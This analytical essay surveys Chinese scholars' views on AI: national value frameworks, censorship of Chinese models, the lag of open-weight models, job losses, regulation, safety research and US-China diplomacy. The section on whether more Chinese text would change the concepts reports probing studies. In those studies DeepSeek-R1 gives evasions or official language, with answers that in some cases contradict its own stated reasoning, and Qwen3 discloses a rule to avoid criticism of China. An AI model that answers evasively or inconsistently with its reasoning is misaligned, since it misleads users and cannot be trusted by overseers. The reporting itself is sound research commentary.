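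The general idea has Xi Jinping's support. In the introduction to Sinification's version of the interview, Farquharson mentions that Xi has praised philosophy and social science as a basis for Chinese frameworks of knowledge. Jin Canrong, a hawkish professor at Renmin University, goes further than Zheng. According to Sinification's September 2025 digest, he calls for a battle against Western "thought colonisation" and the "America-worship" he sees among Chinese academics.

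Other scholars think the project is a mistake. The historian Li Bozhong of Peking University, whose view appears in Sinification's October digest, says that Chinese scholars can't realistically abandon Western frameworks and would have no intellectual foundation if they did. He compares them to practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine, who depend on Western diagnostic equipment. Li and Zheng both want work that foreigners can understand, and both despise empty sloganeering, but they disagree about whether scholars can use Western methods without adopting Western theories. Li seems to have the stronger argument, because methods usually carry some theory with them. A survey of "public trust", for example, assumes that there is a public, separate from the government, whose trust can be measured.

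### Liu Jia: one world-view or many

Liu Jia, who works on brain science and AI at Tsinghua University, argues in Farquharson's round-up that developers build values into a model through its algorithms and training, so every model has a kind of "sovereignty-consciousness" (主权意识). He worries that a single world-view might dominate globally if one country's models reached AGI first. He wants countries to develop their own models and hopes for "harmony in difference", a Confucian phrase.

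The White House apparently shares his premise. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values", as ChinaFile notes. But if Zheng is right about DeepSeek, Liu Jia's remedy won't work by itself, because twenty national models that learned from the same English-language scholarship would have much the same world-view. James Wang, a venture investor, told ChinaFile that the data everyone uses is "largely the same". Liu Jia's plan also does nothing to protect differences within a country. A government that controlled its national model could use it to make its citizens' views more uniform.

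### Would more Chinese text change the concepts?

Chinese models already give different answers from American ones on some subjects. A 2023 Chinese law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that harms the nation's image. ChinaFile reports that three researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek-R1. The model left fewer than 2% of them unanswered. More often it replied with evasions or official language, and in over 11% of cases its final answer didn't match the question or the reasoning it had written out beforehand. The China Media Project, a research group based in the United States, got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the points it would follow when describing China's international reputation, and one was to avoid anything negative or critical.

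So Zheng exaggerates if he means that DeepSeek and ChatGPT give users the same answers about China. But his complaint is about concepts, and these tests mostly measured positions. DeepSeek's claim that Taiwan belongs to China relies on the idea of state sovereignty, which Chinese thinkers took from European law. The developers have changed the conclusion but kept the framework, much like the economists who changed only their titles. The Californian method looks for gaps between a model's reasoning and its answer, so it would also miss the problem that worries Zheng, because a Western concept could shape both.

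A better test would be to train two models that differ only in their share of Chinese text, ask both to explain something like Shenzhen's growth, and compare the concepts they use. Zheng's own argument suggests that extra Chinese text would make little difference at first. He says that even when Chinese scholars tell a Chinese story, "the theoretical framework is still Western", so adding more existing Chinese social science would mostly teach a model the same theories in another language. Scholars would have to write the new theories before engineers could use them. Even then, the new work would be a tiny fraction of the training data, and developers would probably have to give it extra weight later in training.

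The 2023 law makes this harder. Zheng wants China to explain itself in academic language and warns against too much "political correctness" in social science. He also wants openness, by which he means that foreigners should be able to follow and test Chinese ideas. But a developer who must protect the nation's image has good reason to leave out honest accounts of Chinese failures. Zheng's favourite example depends on such an account, because the failure of earlier uprisings led Mao to change strategy. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that political censorship also affects a model's training data and so its reliability on other subjects. Zheng's call for openness seems sincere, but it conflicts with the rules Chinese developers work under.

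Those rules have much less effect once a model leaves China. Most of DeepSeek's censorship applies to its official app and website, and people who run the model on their own computers avoid much of it, though some of the bias comes from training and is hard to remove. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a modified version, which it said was free of the censorship and pro-Beijing bias. This suggests a cheaper way to achieve what Liu Jia wants. A country that can't afford to build a model could adapt an open-weight one, though the adapted model would keep any values the country failed to remove.

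### How far behind the best Chinese models are

By December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had replaced DeepSeek's models as the strongest Chinese open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The figure of about three months for early December adds the 29 days since that release to the 64-day gap.

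R1 also looks less exceptional than its reputation in Raschka's numbers, which put Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, only 71 days behind. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds instead that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. It also puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

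At its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier than any previous open-weight model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and below only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which by 3 December led Kimi 368 to 337 on the separate index Raschka uses. These comparisons exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached Kimi's level earlier in private, in which case the real gap is larger than his figures.

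## AI risk, regulation and diplomacy in the translated texts

Di Dongsheng wants China to win the AI contest, but he is pessimistic about what AI will do to the countries that adopt it, including China. He worries most about its effect on work, and most of the other writers whom Sinification has translated or summarised on AI's dangers share this concern.

### Jobs, and who gets paid once they are gone

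Cars put coachmen out of work but soon created far more jobs for drivers, as well as work for mechanics and road workers. Di thinks AI will not create jobs in this way because robots will make and repair the robots. He expects American AI, which writes and draws, to replace mainly arts graduates, and Chinese AI to do more damage to scientists and engineers. He therefore sees little value in the common Chinese advice to study a technical subject. He writes that knowledge in every field will lose most of its value, though people who can give clients "emotional value" might still "live with some dignity". In the future he predicts, having a job is a privilege and most people contribute to society mainly by consuming.

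Di gives no employment figures. His most vivid example is the robotic café at MegaRobo, which can make a thousand drinks a day with a human "manager" who only restocks it. This shows that a machine can replace baristas, but not what happens to them afterwards. If customers will pay for emotional value, providing it is a job, and Di doesn't explain why there should be so few such jobs.

Jiang Xiaojuan, who chairs China's National Data Expert Advisory Committee, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies, which pushed workers into neighbouring jobs that needed similar skills. In Sinocism's *American Decline, Chinese Exposure* (2026), the digest that Sinification prepared for June, she argues that AI shrinks the same kinds of work in every industry at once. A bookkeeper who loses her job at a factory can't move to a hospital if the hospital is cutting bookkeepers too. Jiang also points out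 that China gives companies tax rebates for buying equipment but nothing comparable for hiring people.

Huang Yiping, an economist at Peking University, fears a "substitution spiral", according to Sinocism's May digest, *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026). A firm that replaces workers with AI cuts its costs, but those workers were other firms' customers. As wages and spending fall, the other firms come under pressure to cut costs, so they replace more workers.

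Zhou Tianyong, once a senior figure in the Party's theoretical establishment, is more concerned with timing. Sinification published a piece by him in autumn 2026 under the title *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform*. In a passage that Reletter reproduces, he calls the hope that AI will create more jobs a hypothesis and asks that, even if it proves correct, "how long will it take?" Five days after the piece appeared, the newsletter's October economic digest included a heading for "AI and jobs", alongside stimulus and exports.

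Sinocism's *Triangles and Chokepoints* (2026), the April digest, includes two proposals for supporting people who lose their jobs to AI. Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, prefers a universal basic income to giving everybody shares in AI assets, because it is simpler and more universal. Cao Heping, of Peking University, would give people accounts for the data they generate in daily life and when they use AI models, and pay them an income from it. AI companies would recover their costs, with support capped at about 2.7 times what they put in and returns regulated near 15%, and society would share the later gains. Cai's plan looks better suited to the problem, because Cao's accounts would reward people for producing data, and people who lose their jobs don't necessarily produce more of it than people who keep them.

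The Chinese government is also worried about AI's effect on employment. Its labour ministry announced on 27 January 2026 that it would issue official documents on the subject, according to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*. The newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, had discussed legislation on it in November 2025.

Di thinks AI is dividing humanity into those who control it and those it controls. He expects the first group to be healthy, intelligent and long-lived, and the second to be poor, ignorant and sickly, living inside an illusion designed for them. He proposes the gap between the two groups as the only test of whether a country is socialist, openly capitalist or pretending to be socialist. This is a bold proposal to print in a Chinese university journal, because any reader can apply the test to China.

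Di thinks Marx underestimated the darker side of human nature when he expected abundance to let society distribute goods according to need. Once most people's labour is unnecessary, Di expects "distribution according to disruption", with groups deliberately making trouble to get paid. Something like this may already have happened. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that Chinese officials began to take job losses seriously partly because of a brief social-media storm over robotaxis in Wuhan. He had also heard that drivers were organising a strike. His evidence is second-hand, from several members of China's AI policy community, and official attention is not yet a subsidy.

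Di doesn't connect any of this with his plan to win over third countries with cheap Chinese AI. By his own account, that AI would destroy jobs there and create few new ones, while the data went to China. The division he describes between controllers and controlled would then be partly a division between countries.

Zheng Yongnian worries more about people's minds. In the interview that Sinification reprinted, he says that earlier industrial revolutions freed people from physical labour, while AI frees them from intellectual labour, so many may become unable to think. He calls this "artificial ignorance", a harm that people do to themselves. He offers no evidence, but the worry isn't silly, since many people did become unfit once they no longer had to do physical work.

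### Whether to loosen the rules

Despite this fear, Zheng wants China to regulate AI less. He places China between the United States, which had no federal framework for AI when he spoke in September 2025, and the European Union, whose over-regulation he calls "a very sad story". He thinks Europe will find it hard to change course. Some European leaders want to free their own AI companies from rules while tightening the rules on American ones, but the EU has committed to consistency.

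Zheng would keep proper protection for workers and the environment but relax the rules that stop companies from using new technology. Otherwise, he argues, the technology will go to the United States, and Chinese companies will remain in "involution", the Chinese term for exhausting competition in which nobody gets ahead.

His example is Manus, an AI start-up from Wuhan that moved to Singapore. He doesn't name the Chinese rule that drove it out, so it is hard to tell whether looser regulation would have kept it in China. Beijing drew a different lesson. According to James Farquharson's introduction to the April 2026 digest, the government had recently ordered the cancellation of a deal between Manus and the American company Meta. In the same digest, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University concludes from the case that commercial interests in sensitive AI must give way to national-security review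 wherever staff, technology, data or foreign capital create a strategic risk.

Zheng and Zhao are both responding to the danger that China will lose its AI companies. Zheng would make it more attractive to stay. Zhao's approach of making it harder to leave could worsen the problem, because founders who expect such a policy have a reason to start their companies abroad.

Xue Zhaofeng, an economist who teaches at Peking University, doubts that regulators can control some of AI's effects. In Sinification's October 2025 digest, he says that people will keep giving up their privacy and data analysis will keep sorting them into finer groups, whatever regulators do. He advises regulators to weigh the cost of each intervention against its benefit and to expect to "advance and retreat in battle".

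Di asks whether the AI age calls for free expression and competition from below or control from above, and suggests only that a balance might exist between the two. His own forecast suggests that the government needs some free expression, because it can't buy off discontented groups without knowing who they are. Sheehan notes that the Party closely watches what makes people angry online, and it would lose that warning if censors removed angry posts too quickly. Di doesn't draw this conclusion, and perhaps he couldn't have printed it.

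### The missing safety researchers

All these dangers come from AI that works more or less as its makers intend. Researchers who study loss of control worry instead about an AI system that pursues aims its developers didn't choose and that they can't stop. Di's phrase about people whom AI controls describes rule by the people who own the machines, though it may sound like loss of control. He also thinks superintelligence may never arrive, so he has no need to ask what it would do.

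The AI sections of six monthly digests, for October 2025 and April to August 2026, contain sixteen entries, none about loss of control. Engineers or computer scientists wrote only three of them. Tang Zhimin discusses chip architecture in the October digest, and Liu Shaoshan discusses cheap electricity in the August digest, Sinocism's *Changes Unseen, Strategies Uncharted*.

The third, Zhu Songchun, comes closest to discussing safety. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in the July digest from Sinocism he argues that values rather than data should lead intelligence, and that Chinese thought about the "heart" points to a path to AGI. But he is writing about China's dependence on American ideas, and the summary does not cover whether people could control the resulting AGI.

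The digests give a little more space to international rules. In the June digest, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists AI safety among the "low-sensitivity" subjects on which China and Europe could cooperate. In the May digest, Wang Wen and Ding Zhuang of Renmin University argue that the West's "ethics first" standards hold back countries that develop AI later, while security exemptions leave Western governments free to do as they like. The editors passed over most of the commentary on the international AI organisation that Xi Jinping announced in July 2026, so the digests carry less of the official position than they might have.

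Elsewhere in China, safety gets more attention. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment treats the launch as important evidence about a country that has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes safety and governance among the main subjects of its coverage of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

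Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, on the grounds that intellectual leaders give clues to future policy. Des Garets Geddes makes much the same case for reading establishment intellectuals, but none of these three scientists appears in the six digests. Rebecca Arcesati's introduction to Di's essay does mention a debate about AI risk among China's leading technical experts.

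A lack of interest among foreign readers probably doesn't explain the gap. When Jeffrey Ding let subscribers to his newsletter choose a text, they voted overwhelmingly for a technical institute's white paper, as he reports in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Chinese readers are interested too. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay on AI's dangers. The next day AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese platform WeChat, gave its followers a faithful and earnest summary, according to Duff (2026) in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. But dramatic warnings attract clicks, and the summary doesn't show that AI Era or its readers accepted Amodei's argument.

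Sinification under-represents technical safety researchers, at least in these six digests. Someone who relied on them would think Chinese experts fear AI mainly because it could cause unemployment. That may well be true of the economists and international-relations scholars the newsletter follows most closely.

The China Media Project urges caution about the growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese views on AI safety are converging with their own. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 can mean either AI safety or AI security. The project calls a pledge on it by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and others an example of "imagined convergence". The digests use "AI safety" for Sun Chenghao and "AI security" for Zhao Minghao without giving the original Chinese, and both may have used the same term.

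### From commentary to diplomacy

Des Garets Geddes has also used this kind of commentary to discuss diplomacy on a subject other than AI. After Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, died in November 2023, des Garets Geddes wrote a guest essay for Sinocism about the tributes from Chinese scholars. He reads their praise as partly a complaint about American diplomacy today, which many of them think pays too much attention to values. He also thinks several of them were projecting onto Kissinger their own view of the world, in which national interests come first. A diplomat could learn from this that these scholars want a counterpart whose interests they can calculate.

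Des Garets Geddes concludes that it would be wrong to attribute one cynical view to China's whole intellectual elite. Wang Yizhou of Peking University called some of Kissinger's secret diplomacy "murderous", and even some of Kissinger's admirers regretted his disregard for smaller countries. Des Garets Geddes also concludes that a single person can hold beliefs that seem to contradict each other. Di, for example, expects AI to impoverish a large part of humanity and wants to export it at a loss.

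Des Garets Geddes doesn't appear to have written anything directly about AI talks between China and the United States. The implications below are inferences from the translated texts, and he may not agree with them.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a government-level dialogue on AI. Singer (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that earlier dialogues failed, but he thinks this one could be different. The following month the Party's main newspaper called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, according to Tian's *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. Before the summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the two sides could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical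 cooperation, and their agreement to hold a dialogue is still mostly procedural.

The Wire China lists three AI topics that American media reported for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. It notes that there was no official confirmation.

Job losses are not on that list, although the translated authors discuss them more than any other danger. Officials could usefully compare policies on retraining or basic income, but neither country needs the other's agreement to protect its own workers, so they have little to negotiate. The pace of automation is an exception. If Zheng is right that technology flows to whichever country regulates it least, each government will hesitate to slow down alone. A joint slowdown, however, would be far more ambitious than anything on the reported agenda.

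Parity looks like a more promising basis for talks. In the June digest, Zhou Bo, a senior fellow at Tsinghua, interprets the new official "strategic stability" formula for relations as American recognition of China as an equal. Huang Ping argues that the two countries are in the same generation of AI. That would support talks between equals, because neither country could expect to win by waiting.

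Huang himself wants the dialogue mainly so that China can help write the rules before other countries settle on standards that work against its products, an opportunity he described in May as narrowing. He advised Beijing to approach each American faction differently, for example by offering Trump visible wins and the technology right market access. By July he was warning that Chinese AI had won the battle of "good enough and cheap" but not that of "the strongest", and that the United States was holding back by choice. If he is right, parity may not last long enough to be the basis for much.

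China's fear of falling behind could be a stronger motive. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argues that Beijing worries about American companies developing powerful cyber tools and denying China access to them, which would leave Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. This gives China an incentive to agree on practices for misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. Kissinger's Chinese admirers like to calculate interests of this sort, so an American negotiator would probably do better to start there than with shared values.

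Autonomous weapons will be harder to agree on. Wang Fan, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, suggests in the August digest that competition in AI could end the stalemate produced by nuclear deterrence, and that wars might again have clear winners. The Chinese and American governments both have reason to prevent that, but each also has reason to gain the advantage first. In the May digest, Zhang Zhan, the political commissar of China's National University of Defense Technology, wants to turn advances in AI into combat power. Dai Mingjie, a researcher in Guangzhou, complains there that Chinese AI is used too much for consumer entertainment while American AI is used in war.

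Rivalry in third countries could make open-source misuse the hardest of the three topics. Di counts on free Chinese models to win over foreign developers. Huang, who would settle for a draw, also opposes restricting foreign access to China's strongest models. An American proposal to limit such models because criminals might misuse them could be sincere, but Di and Huang would probably see it as an attempt to take away China's main advantage abroad, much as Wang Wen and Ding Zhuang see Western ethical standards. A narrower agreement to test models for dangerous abilities before release might have a better chance, since China could accept it and keep most of its models open. The two sides would still have to decide what to do if a leading Chinese model failed.
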